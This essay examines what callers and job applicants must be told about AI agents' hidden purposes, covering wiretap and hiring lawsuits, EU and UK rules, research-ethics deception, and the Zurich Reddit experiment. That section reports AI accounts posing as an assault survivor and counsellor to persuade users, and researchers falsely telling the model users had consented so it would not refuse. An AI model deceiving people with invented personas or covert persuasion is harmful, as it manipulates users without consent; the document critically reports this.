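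After the first dismissal, Lisota filed an amended complaint arguing that the AI tools were optional additions to the phone service, according to lawsnap's *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?* Judge Jenkins dismissed that complaint too, on 24 July 2026. Lisota had warned that the companies' argument would leave the exemption without any limit, but the judge replied that the facts "fall well within the one that plainly exists", as quoted by Busch in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. This time the dismissal was with prejudice, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*, so Lisota can't file the claim again.

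Plaintiffs in California have also lost once judges looked at evidence instead of allegations. In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld a lower court's ruling, made without a trial, against a customer who had sued the shoe company. In June 2026, Papa John's and its call centre company, Cognizant, won a case under section 632.7, which covers calls between particular kinds of telephone. Cognizant's staff took calls on internet-connected computers, which the judge held were not any of the listed kinds. A caller cannot know what equipment is at the other end, so this is a poor basis for deciding whether she is entitled to know about a recording. Even Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), which celebrates the ruling, tells companies to treat such technical defences as a backup to clear disclosure.

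Plaintiffs who rely on the capability test may also struggle in federal court, where they must show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that a supplier's mere ability to misuse data may not qualify after *Popa v. Microsoft*, which concerned routine website tracking and involved no embarrassing or otherwise private information. This would be a bigger problem for Ambriz than for Taylor, because Taylor gave her card details to a company that advertised its use of calls. But it might not defeat either claim, since Judge Jenkins accepted that secret live listening is similar enough to a traditional invasion of privacy for Lisota to sue.

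An early version of California's Senate Bill 690 would have exempted interception for a "commercial business purpose", according to the National Law Review. That exemption might have legalised most suppliers' use of calls for training. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 only limits private lawsuits over website and app tools that log who is communicating with whom. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not affect claims under sections 631 and 632, according to Venable's *State Quick Hits* (2026).

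### Secondary purposes that wiretap law misses

Suppose Ana takes her interview call in California. If the supplier keeps her recording to train its speech model and nobody has told her, she has much the same claim as Taylor.

She would struggle to use section 631 against the pay survey. Her employer is a party to the call, and selling her salary figure afterwards is more like repeating a conversation later, which *Ribas* distinguished from eavesdropping on it live. Whether she could use section 631 against the stress score depends on who produces the score and when. If the employer runs its own software on the recording the next day, no outsider has heard the call in transit. If the supplier scores her voice live and can reuse the results, she could argue that the supplier was eavesdropping, as the plaintiff did against Invoca.

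The same gap affects Ben. Section 631 may give him a claim against a supplier that trains on his support call, but it doesn't stop his provider from adding his answers to a sales list. If the provider builds its own agent, no supplier is involved, so the provider can train on his call without breaking section 631. The provider still needs his consent under section 632 to record a confidential call.

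### What an adequate notice would say

Many companies open their calls with "This call may be recorded". This helps them under section 632, because a caller who has heard it can't reasonably expect that nobody is recording. It helps less under section 631, because Ben would take it to mean that his internet provider is recording. He wouldn't learn that another company is on the line or that it plans to keep the recording for itself. Farley and Saladrigas warn that this sentence may not be enough when a third party analyses the call live.

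The law firm Wilson Sonsini suggests that the agent say at the start that it is an AI and that the call is being recorded. It also suggests that the deployer either prohibit the supplier from using recordings to improve its products, both by contract and in the software's settings, or have the agent say that a third party operates it. The firm adds that some courts may require both the prohibition and the announcement. Only the prohibition removes the secondary purpose, because the announcement just identifies who is listening.

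ElevenLabs, which supplies voice agents, publishes notices for its customers to adapt. Under its *Disclosure requirements*, those customers must tell people immediately before the conversation that they are interacting with an AI, that the conversation is being recorded, and that it may be shared with ElevenLabs and outside suppliers of language models. Such a notice would have addressed the central problem in Taylor's case, because she would have known that Domino's wasn't the only company involved.

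The sample wording is less consistent. The written version names ElevenLabs and lists the purposes, including to "train machine learning models". The spoken version says only that the call may be shared with "service providers" for "quality assurance and service improvement purposes", and refers the caller to a privacy policy on the web. It doesn't mention training. It also doesn't name ElevenLabs, so it arguably falls short of the company's own requirement to say that recordings may be shared with ElevenLabs. European regulators have also rejected vague wording like "service improvement".

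ElevenLabs makes deployers solely responsible for complying with the law, which makes sense to the extent that they control the greeting. But a deployer that copies the spoken sample could expose both companies to a claim, because section 631 covers both the company that listens and the one that helps it.

A better notice for Ben's call would take about ten seconds: "I'm an AI assistant run by Acme Voice for your internet provider. Acme records this call and uses recordings to train its speech software. Is that all right, or would you like me to turn that off?" Here the agent names the supplier, says what the supplier does and asks for an answer. It also avoids "may", because a caller learns very little from that word if the company records every call.

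The notice has to come before Ben says anything of substance. Loeb & Loeb recommend that, before a live agent or supplier joins the line, callers hear a recording notice they can't skip. This is hard to do when the supplier's agent answers the phone, as ConverseNow's did, because the supplier is then on the line from the start. The provider can play its own message before connecting the agent, or the agent can give the notice in its first sentence and discard anything Ben says before he responds to it.

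If Ben says no to training, the agent needs a way to exclude his call from Acme's training data and still fix his router. If Acme offers only a single setting for all of a deployer's calls, the agent can't honour his refusal and shouldn't offer him the choice. The provider would then have to turn training off for all its customers or give Ben another way to get help, such as a human on a line that Acme doesn't record.

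## What job applicants must be told about how interviews are used

A job applicant is less free to refuse than Ben, who can turn down model training, ask for a human and still get his router fixed. An applicant who objects to part of an AI interview may be rejected for it and never learn why. The hidden purpose may also be to judge her, as with the stress score in Ana's case. Lawyers and legislators have responded by using old laws on lie detectors and background checks and by writing new ones.

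### Why an applicant's consent is rarely free

The UK's ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated hiring, according to its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Most relied on candidates' consent or a contract as their legal basis for using the tools. The ICO's *Lawful basis* explains why neither usually works. Candidates may fear that refusing will end their application, so their consent is unlikely to be freely given. An employer also has no contract with people it is only considering.

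One employer in the ICO's report used a behavioural assessment to choose who to interview. The employer offered candidates a "not consenting" option, but anyone who chose it had to email a reason, and the recruitment team would then phone to discuss it. The ICO considered this consent invalid, partly because people don't have to justify a refusal and partly because the employer hadn't explained what information the assessment collected.

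The ICO accepts consent in narrow situations, for example if the employer offers a route without automated decisions and doesn't disadvantage those who take it. Otherwise it thinks employers should usually rely on legitimate interests. The employer then weighs the competing interests itself, so the applicant depends even more on knowing what the tool is for, because she can't object to a use she doesn't know about.

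The ICO's *Data protection and recruitment* says employers should generally avoid using candidates' information in ways candidates wouldn't reasonably expect or haven't heard about. The ICO counts a decision not to shortlist someone as expected, even if it is unwelcome. Applicants know that an interviewer will judge them, but they may not know what the interviewer is judging or who else will use their answers.

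### Baker v. CVS Health

Massachusetts bans employers from using lie detectors on applicants. JD Supra's *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* explains that the ban covers polygraphs and any other device or written examination that an employer uses to detect deception, verify truthfulness or give an opinion on someone's honesty. Job applications must also carry a notice that such tests are unlawful.

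Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply chain job in about January 2021. CVS had him record answers to set questions on HireVue, a video interview platform. Some questions were about integrity, and the application lacked the required notice, according to New England Biz Law Update (2024). Baker alleged that software analysed applicants' faces and voices and that CVS used the results to score traits such as honesty. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, he called the interview a lie detector test and said he would not have taken part if CVS had told him so.

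CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, arguing that applicants had no right to sue over the notice and that its absence hadn't injured Baker. Judge Patti Saris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts rejected both arguments in *Baker v. CVS Health Corp* on 16 February 2024. ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants* quotes her reasoning on injury, which was that the notice wouldn't have told Baker that the interview was a lie detector test, but "it would have primed him to view the interview more critically".

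The parties settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector test. The ruling still helps applicants because Judge Saris accepted that missing information can harm someone by leaving her less wary. But the Massachusetts notice is a poor substitute for telling applicants an interview's purpose, because an employer could print the notice on every form and still not mention that software scores the interview.

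A missing notice is also much easier to prove than a hidden honesty score. Within two months of the settlement, Baker's lawyers had filed two more class actions against retailers over missing notices. Each violation carries damages of at least $500, according to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice*.

A later applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, had less success when he sued JPMorgan over a HireVue interview that he alleged had analysed his language, tone and facial cues. The court dismissed his lie detector claim as "wholly conclusory", according to a case summary, *Employment* (2025). HireVue often develops its scoring criteria with each employer, so employers could use the same platform for many purposes, lawful or unlawful, and his complaint did not show that JPMorgan had used it to detect lies.

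The court's logic is sound, but it puts applicants in a difficult position. The test's legality depends on the employer's purpose, and applicants must plausibly allege what that purpose is before they can demand the employer's documents. An employer that says nothing about what its scores measure is therefore harder to sue than one that advertises an honesty score. Requiring employers to state their purpose would remove this advantage.

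### The Illinois video interview law

Illinois imposes such a duty for one type of interview. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* applies to employers that ask applicants for jobs in Illinois to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse them. It took effect on 1 January 2020. The employer must do the following:

1. Before the interview, tell the applicant that AI may analyse the video and consider her fitness for the job.
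2. Explain, also in advance, how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate people.
3. Obtain her consent before the interview. If she refuses, the employer may not use AI to evaluate her.
4. Share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate her.
5. Delete the video within 30 days if she asks, and have anyone who received a copy delete it too.

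The explanation in the second step comes closest to purpose disclosure. An employer that scored voices for stress would have to say at least that the software considers how applicants speak, but it wouldn't have to publish the formula.

The consent step protects applicants less than it appears to. The Act stops the employer from running AI on the video of someone who refuses, but it doesn't require a person to watch the video instead. An applicant who suspects that she will be considered last if she refuses is in the position that the ICO described.

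The limit on sharing also leaves room for suppliers to train models on interview videos. An employer may share a video with a supplier that needs it for scoring, and the supplier could argue that the Act restricts who receives the video, not what a permitted recipient does with it. If the applicant later asks for deletion, every copy must be deleted, but a model already trained on the video is probably not a copy.

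The Act would not cover Ana's interview because hers is a phone call. Its phrase "applicant-submitted videos" also fits an uploaded recording better than a live conversation with an AI interviewer. A newer Illinois law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to tell applicants when they use AI in any employment decision, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *AI workplace protections Illinois*. The law leaves the details of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights.

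### The claim that applicant scores are consumer reports

A lawsuit against the recruitment software company Eightfold relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970 because companies were compiling secret files on people's debts, habits and reputations. The law requires an employer that wants a "consumer report" on an applicant to first tell her in writing and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy, and she can dispute any errors.

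In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, two California applicants argue that Eightfold produces such reports without following these rules. According to their complaint, Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and gives the scores to employers, who often look only at the people near the top. The applicants say that Eightfold uses social media profiles, location data and device activity as well as the application. The software also labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

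A score of this kind fits much of the statute's definition of a consumer report, which includes information about someone's character or personal characteristics that an employer uses to decide whether to hire her. But the report must also come from a "consumer reporting agency", a company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates consumer information to supply reports to others.

Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026) reports that the company says it uses what applicants choose to submit and what its customers authorise, and that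 candidates can view their data and correct errors. The applicants say they had no chance to do either. Much therefore depends on where Eightfold's data comes from, which the court can't settle from the complaint alone.

The applicants also rely on a 2024 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the FCRA. The bureau said that a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if it scored one employer's applicants with data from other employers. On this reading, a supplier's secondary purpose helps bring it under the FCRA, much as it does under California's wiretap statute. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, so the applicants can't cite it as current guidance, but the FCRA hasn't changed and the court could still reach the same conclusion.

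The case has since moved to a federal court in California. On 1 October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the consumer reporting theory as untested.

If the applicants win, people in their position will see the report before the employer acts on it, which will tell them more than any general AI notice would. But the theory requires an outside company, so it wouldn't cover an employer that ran its own stress software on its own recording. It probably wouldn't cover a pay survey that published only average salaries either, since an average isn't a report on any particular person.

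### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

European law bans some uses of interviews instead of requiring notice. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. In its non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment. An employer can't avoid the ban by getting an applicant's consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

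The ban's reach depends on the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which is inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that infers an applicant's mood from a written transcript falls outside the definition, even though the applicant may find it just as intrusive.

The stress measured by Ana's score probably counts as an emotion under the Act, because the employer wants to know how she feels under questioning and the guidelines favour a broad reading of "emotion". However, a supplier might argue that stress belongs with fatigue. The Act's recitals list emotions such as anger, embarrassment and excitement, and exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue.

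Personality scoring is a bigger gap in the ban. The ICO found tools that evaluated the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict candidates' personality types. A personality trait isn't an emotion, so a supplier might stay outside the ban by reporting "resilience" instead of "stress". If the software infers nervousness from someone's speech and converts it into a resilience score, the ban should still apply, but the applicant and the employer may both be unable to see that step.

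When the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, Article 26(11) will require employers to tell applicants if they use personality scoring or most other kinds of recruitment AI to make or assist decisions about them. A recital adds that the notice should include the system's intended purpose and the type of decision it makes. Lawmakers postponed this duty from August 2026, and until it applies, European applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR, which already requires the employer to state every purpose. If software alone makes a decision with serious effects, the employer must also give meaningful information about the logic involved.

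Even the 2027 notice will cover the system's purpose, not every use of the recording. An employer could satisfy Article 26(11) by telling Ana that the AI ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, without mentioning the pay survey.

### What audits have found

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports on audits, from August 2023 to May 2024, of companies that make AI hiring tools. Most had reused candidates' information to train, test or maintain their tools, and several had also used it to develop other products. Many could not show that this reuse was compatible with their original purpose for collecting it. Their privacy policies didn't always mention training, so candidates were unaware of it.

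In one case, a supplier's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the supplier. The contracts didn't make clear who was responsible for informing candidates, so neither the supplier nor the recruiters did so properly.

The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies fully accepted 97% of them. These companies had agreed to be audited, so they may well have been more careful than the rest of the industry. The ICO also left out generative AI and emotion detection, so the results don't directly apply to voice agents like Ana's.

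Some suppliers did much better. One gave each recruiter a separate version of its tool and trained each version only on data from that recruiter's candidates. Others, which made assessment games, explained how they had trained their tools and pointed candidates to the explanation in the invitation.

The ICO found similar problems among employers. Its *Key findings* reports that candidates could usually tell that an employer was using an automated tool, but most privacy notices were too general to explain what happened to candidates' information. Some only referred to another company's policy. The ICO saw no employers using emotion detection in video interviews, which suggests that scores like Ana's are uncommon in the UK, at least among employers willing to talk to a regulator.

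Employers can't explain what their suppliers haven't told them, and Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) suggests that suppliers may not tell them much. The campaign group signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and submitted applications from invented candidates for invented jobs. Talenteria gave the same CV for the same legal job scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The group also gave identical scripted answers in 16 sessions with Talenteria's AI video interviewer, whose scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

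Both platforms generated short summaries of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, but neither showed how it had converted them into a score. When the group added a requirement for one of several languages to a job on Manatal, a candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications.

Talenteria (2026) replied that its product supports recruiters and doesn't replace them. The company has since changed its models and scoring, and recruiters can now override the CV match score. Privacy International tested only two platforms and couldn't see what real candidates would see, so its results show more about what employers know than about what applicants are told. But if the same answers can produce noticeably different scores, an applicant would want to know that, and "AI will assess your interview" doesn't tell her.

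### Whether suppliers train on interviews

Almost all the suppliers the ICO audited had trained and tested their tools on candidates' information that they had already collected through recruiters. They had usually removed names or otherwise disguised identities first.

There is less evidence about interviews in particular. One supplier made a tool that scored written answers to interview questions. It anonymised applications and used them to train and test its central model, but disclosed very little about this in its privacy policy. The ICO called the processing "effectively 'invisible'" and likely to be unlawful. The supplier still had to tell candidates, because anonymising their answers was itself a use of their personal data.

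That case concerned written answers, not recordings of voices or faces. Some of the audited suppliers analysed video interviews, so they may have trained on recordings too, but the ICO's general finding doesn't establish that they did. Privacy International's *AI-powered employment practices* warns that companies might reuse facial or voice data from interviews for training. The suspicion is reasonable, but no documented case supports it. An applicant who wants to know about her own recording should ask both the employer and the supplier, since the audit shows that each may assume the other has answered.

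### Whether disclosure lets applicants game the interview

Employers have a practical objection to saying more. If applicants learn how the software scores them, they will give the answers it rewards, and the score will no longer separate good workers from well-prepared applicants. This is a fair reason to keep the scoring key secret, but not to hide the interview's purpose.

An employer could tell applicants, "Our software scores your answers for reliability and teamwork, and a recruiter sees the score." This explains the purpose without revealing which phrases earn points. The Illinois Act similarly requires employers to explain the general types of characteristics the software uses to evaluate applicants. The EU's Court of Justice also took a similar approach in February 2025, in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It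 held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, but not necessarily to the algorithm. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

Telling applicants about most secondary purposes does not help them game the interview. An applicant cannot improve her chances by knowing that a supplier will train on her recording. If Ana hears about the pay survey, she may skip the salary question, but she is entitled to refuse to answer it.

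The objection is stronger when the name of a trait gives away the right answer. Applicants who know that an employer is scoring honesty will try to sound honest, though those in Baker's interview could already guess this from the questions about integrity. With a trait like calmness under pressure, a warning might make the score less accurate, which is a disadvantage for the employer. But without the warning, someone with a stammer or an anxiety disorder has no reason to ask for a different format, and the employer may reject a good worker as a result.

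Keeping the scoring secret didn't prevent gaming in Privacy International's test either. The group had ChatGPT write generic CVs using the wording of the job descriptions. Both platforms tended to score these CVs above the human-written ones, even though they still contained placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Perhaps the software was matching keywords. The test covered only two platforms and two jobs, but it got higher marks without any inside knowledge of the scoring.

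Hiding the criteria can also make an interview a worse test. Policy@Sussex's *Automated job interviews and the implications for young jobseekers* (2021) found that young people were disoriented when they didn't know how recorded interviews worked or who assessed them, and that this might have harmed their performance. Applicants with a paid coach or a friend at the company are more likely to find out what the employer is looking for. Telling every applicant which traits are being assessed reduces that advantage.

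## When a purpose may be withheld until afterwards

Employers fear that applicants will change their answers if they know what an interview measures. Researchers have the same problem with participants, and research ethics allows them to withhold some purposes until a study is over. To do this, they usually have to submit their plans to an independent committee, keep the risks small and tell participants the truth afterwards. A company whose agent has a hidden purpose might want to rely on the same exception.

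### Why some studies fail if people know the purpose

Suppose a university wants to know whether people reveal more about their health to an agent with a warm voice than to one with a flat voice. If the agent explains this purpose at the start, some participants will guard their answers and others will say more to be helpful. The university would then learn little about how people respond to a voice when they aren't thinking about it.

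Researchers can deal with this in three ways:

- Incomplete disclosure leaves out part of the purpose. The agent truthfully says that the study is about how people talk to AI, but doesn't mention the voice. Researchers who study how much chatbots can get people to reveal have used this method.
- Active deception gives a false purpose. The agent says that the university is testing speech recognition.
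- Authorised deception asks permission first. Participants agree to take part after hearing that the researchers will leave something out, or mislead them about it, until the end.

At Brown University, for example, researchers who use authorised deception must tell participants in advance that they won't explain some parts of the study until it has ended.

A partial description can mislead people as effectively as a false one, a point reflected in the half-truth rule in fraud law. Whether the person agreed to wait for the full explanation matters more than whether the description was partial or false. On Dougherty's account of consent, someone who agrees to wait has waived her right to hear the explanation at the start. She has agreed to a surprise about what the researchers are studying, but probably not about who will receive her answers.

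### The Common Rule's five conditions

The main American policy on research with human participants is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991. It covers research that federal agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The current version appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Researchers must normally obtain informed consent, and section 116(b)(1) requires them to give participants "an explanation of the purposes of the research".

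An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves such studies, may let researchers leave that explanation out. Under section 116(f)(3), it must first find and document that:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the change.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the study without it.
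4. The change will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, participants will receive additional relevant information afterwards.

The last condition is the basis for debriefing, though "whenever appropriate" leaves the board some discretion.

The board can drop the statement of purpose, but it can't drop the general requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want when deciding whether to take part. It could therefore allow the university to hide its interest in warm voices, but not a plan to pass the recordings to a health insurer. The general requirement no longer applies if the board waives consent altogether, which it may do under the same five conditions.

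Some universities spell out a similar limit. Under the University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024), researchers shouldn't deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* has much the same rule.

These limits help explain why research ethics can ever allow researchers to hide a material purpose. The voice study's purpose is material because knowing it would change how people answer, but few people would refuse to take part because of it. Arizona's rule doesn't allow researchers to hide a purpose that would also make people refuse.

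The review is supposed to be independent. An IRB has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review except to provide information. If the board rejects a study, the institution's officials can't approve it.

### When people agree in advance to be misled

Section 104(d)(3) of the Common Rule exempts some harmless studies from full review. The participants must be adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief and painless, and the researchers must have no reason to expect it to offend or embarrass anyone. An IRB must check the privacy arrangements unless the researchers protect participants' identities or show that a leak of the answers couldn't cause certain harms, such as damage to someone's job prospects.

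A study that deceives people about its purpose qualifies only if they have authorised the deception. In recommendations published by HHS (2017), an advisory committee described a study that it thought would qualify. Restaurant customers agree, when they phone for a table, to complete an anonymous survey after their meal. The researchers suggest a service charge to only some of them. They don't mention this comparison at first, but they tell all the customers that they will reveal certain things only at the end.

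The committee, however, ruled out a simulated dating app that rejects every student who uses it. The students would know that the researchers were withholding some of their aims, but many would still feel ashamed or humiliated. The committee also ruled out filming pedestrians while researchers alter the timing of a crossing signal, unless the pedestrians have agreed in advance.

Researchers who want to keep data for studies they haven't yet planned can ask for "broad consent". They must describe the types of research they might do. Unless they will give details of each study later, they must also warn participants that they won't hear about individual studies and might have refused some of them. If someone refuses broad consent, an institutional review board can't waive the consent requirement. These disclosures are more candid than a company's notice that it may use conversations for "other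 purposes". The Congressional Research Service notes that policymakers may still need to consider whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse their identifiable information to develop AI.

### What psychologists owe participants afterwards

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant scientific, educational or applied value and no honest method is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

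Psychologists must explain any deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data. That option matters because participants agreed to take part with incomplete information, but the Common Rule doesn't expressly provide it.

The association is revising its code. A draft, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps the explanation and the right to withdraw data, but no longer expressly requires the study's value to be significant. It would also require psychologists who do research outside an institution to meet standards comparable to those for IRB-approved studies. That provision could cover a psychologist who designs interview agents for a start-up. The task force was due to discuss the revision at the association's convention in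 August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

Debriefing doesn't always undo the effects of deception. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students false scores on a test of judgment, then told them the scores were invented. The students still based their ratings of their own ability partly on those scores. A fuller debriefing, which explained how false impressions can persist, worked much better. An agent could easily give a fuller explanation and answer questions about it before ending the conversation.

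### Why experimental economists ban deception

Many experimental economists think psychologists are too permissive about deception. The field's specialist journal, *Experimental Economics*, does not publish studies that deceive participants, and many economics laboratories prohibit them. If a researcher tells people that a stranger will receive the money they give away, the amount they give is evidence of generosity only if they believe the stranger exists. Economists treat this trust as a resource that all laboratories share, because a laboratory that deceives people gets a useful result but may make participants suspicious in other laboratories.

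Psychologists reply that some behaviour, such as conforming to a group, is very hard to study openly, and that a good debriefing can repair trust.

The evidence is mixed on whether deceiving people in a study changes how they behave in later ones. Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter (2008) deceived some participants in an economic game, told them so, and invited everyone to a later study. The deception affected which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played. Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson (2012) ran similar tests and found little sign that deception changed later behaviour. The participants had all volunteered for experiments, so the results may not apply to someone who phones about a broken router.

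Economists mostly object to false statements and are more tolerant of silence. The economist John Hey argued in 1998 that withholding information from participants is very different from giving them wrong information, and that only the second is deception. This distinction is convenient for economists, who also need to keep their hypotheses from participants, and it would permit some seriously misleading omissions.

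The argument about shared trust is probably stronger for commercial agents than for laboratories. Ana can't easily tell a recruiter that sells her answers from one that doesn't, so she may become guarded with both. Survey researchers object to disguised selling for the same reason.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a forum on Reddit, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments there without telling anyone. They reviewed the comments before posting them, according to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025).

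The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts claimed experiences that no model could have had. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists accounts that posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

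The researchers also collected information about the people they were trying to persuade. For the personalised comments, they used another model to guess each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Users might have known that strangers could read their old posts, but they would hardly have expected a university to build profiles from them in order to change their minds.

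The researchers misled the model too. According to iAfrica, they told it that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, presumably so that it would not refuse. An agent often can't check a statement like this, so people outside the conversation have to protect participants.

#### The ethics review

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the project examined using AI to reduce political polarisation and that the forum experiment was one of its four studies. The committee considered that study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

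The researchers broke the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. But the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding", a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. An American IRB, by contrast, can refuse to approve a study it covers and can suspend one that breaks its conditions. The moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. Under the Common Rule, researchers need the IRB's approval before making such a change, except to remove an immediate hazard.

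#### Reaction and aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April 2025. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance made the study crucial. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also said their work could help protect online communities from malicious uses of AI.

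Few people accepted this defence. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted by Sharwood in The Register, described it as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias defended independent research on technology but called this experiment unethical.

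Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval, though the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers decided not to publish their results. The committee promised to adopt a stricter review process and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

#### Whether the concealment was necessary

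In their draft paper, the researchers reported that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. These results don't show how persuasive an honest AI would have been. An invented assault survivor may change minds because readers trust her experience. People had also screened the AI's comments, which may have made them more persuasive.

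The Common Rule didn't govern this Swiss study, but its conditions are still a useful test. Fiesler rightly rejected the idea that the study was low-risk. A survivor of assault might confide in an AI that claimed to be a fellow survivor or a counsellor. The users had also chosen a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments, so the experiment violated a condition on which they took part.

The researchers' better argument was that people on a real forum behave differently from people in a laboratory. Users who knew that some comments came from AI might have spent their time trying to identify them. But other methods could have answered much of the question. OpenAI had tested its models in a closed setting by having them reply to posts from the same forum and asking testers to judge the replies.

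Later experiments have studied AI persuasion much more extensively without anyone posing as a member of an online community. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including champion debaters. In a further study, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

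Some questions can be studied only if participants don't know the aim. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

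Kalla could not have measured covert persuasion if the chatbot had announced that it was trying to persuade people, so concealment has a stronger justification in that study than on Reddit. Users of r/changemyview already expected people to argue with them, but they didn't know that they were arguing with software, that the personal stories were false, or that they were in an experiment. A study of willing debaters who knew that some of their opponents might be AI would have lost some realism but avoided most of the harm. Even so, Kalla's eight-week intervention wouldn't qualify for the Common Rule's exemption for brief interventions, since the advisory committee suggested a limit of a few hours on a single day.

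### Agents that run studies themselves

In Zurich, people designed the study and checked each comment, but agents are starting to do more of this work. *Virtuous Machines* (2025) describes an AI system that designed psychological studies of visual memory, mental rotation and mental imagery, and collected data online from 288 people. That year, the organisers of AI Village, a public project where several models work together on open-ended goals, asked the models to run an experiment on human participants. The agents recruited a few dozen people and took up their time with a study that any competent reviewer would have sent back, because it left out the experimental condition and so had nothing to compare.

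In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. The participants knew what the interviews were about. Researchers usually have no reason to hide the purpose of such studies, and using an agent makes that purpose easier to explain.

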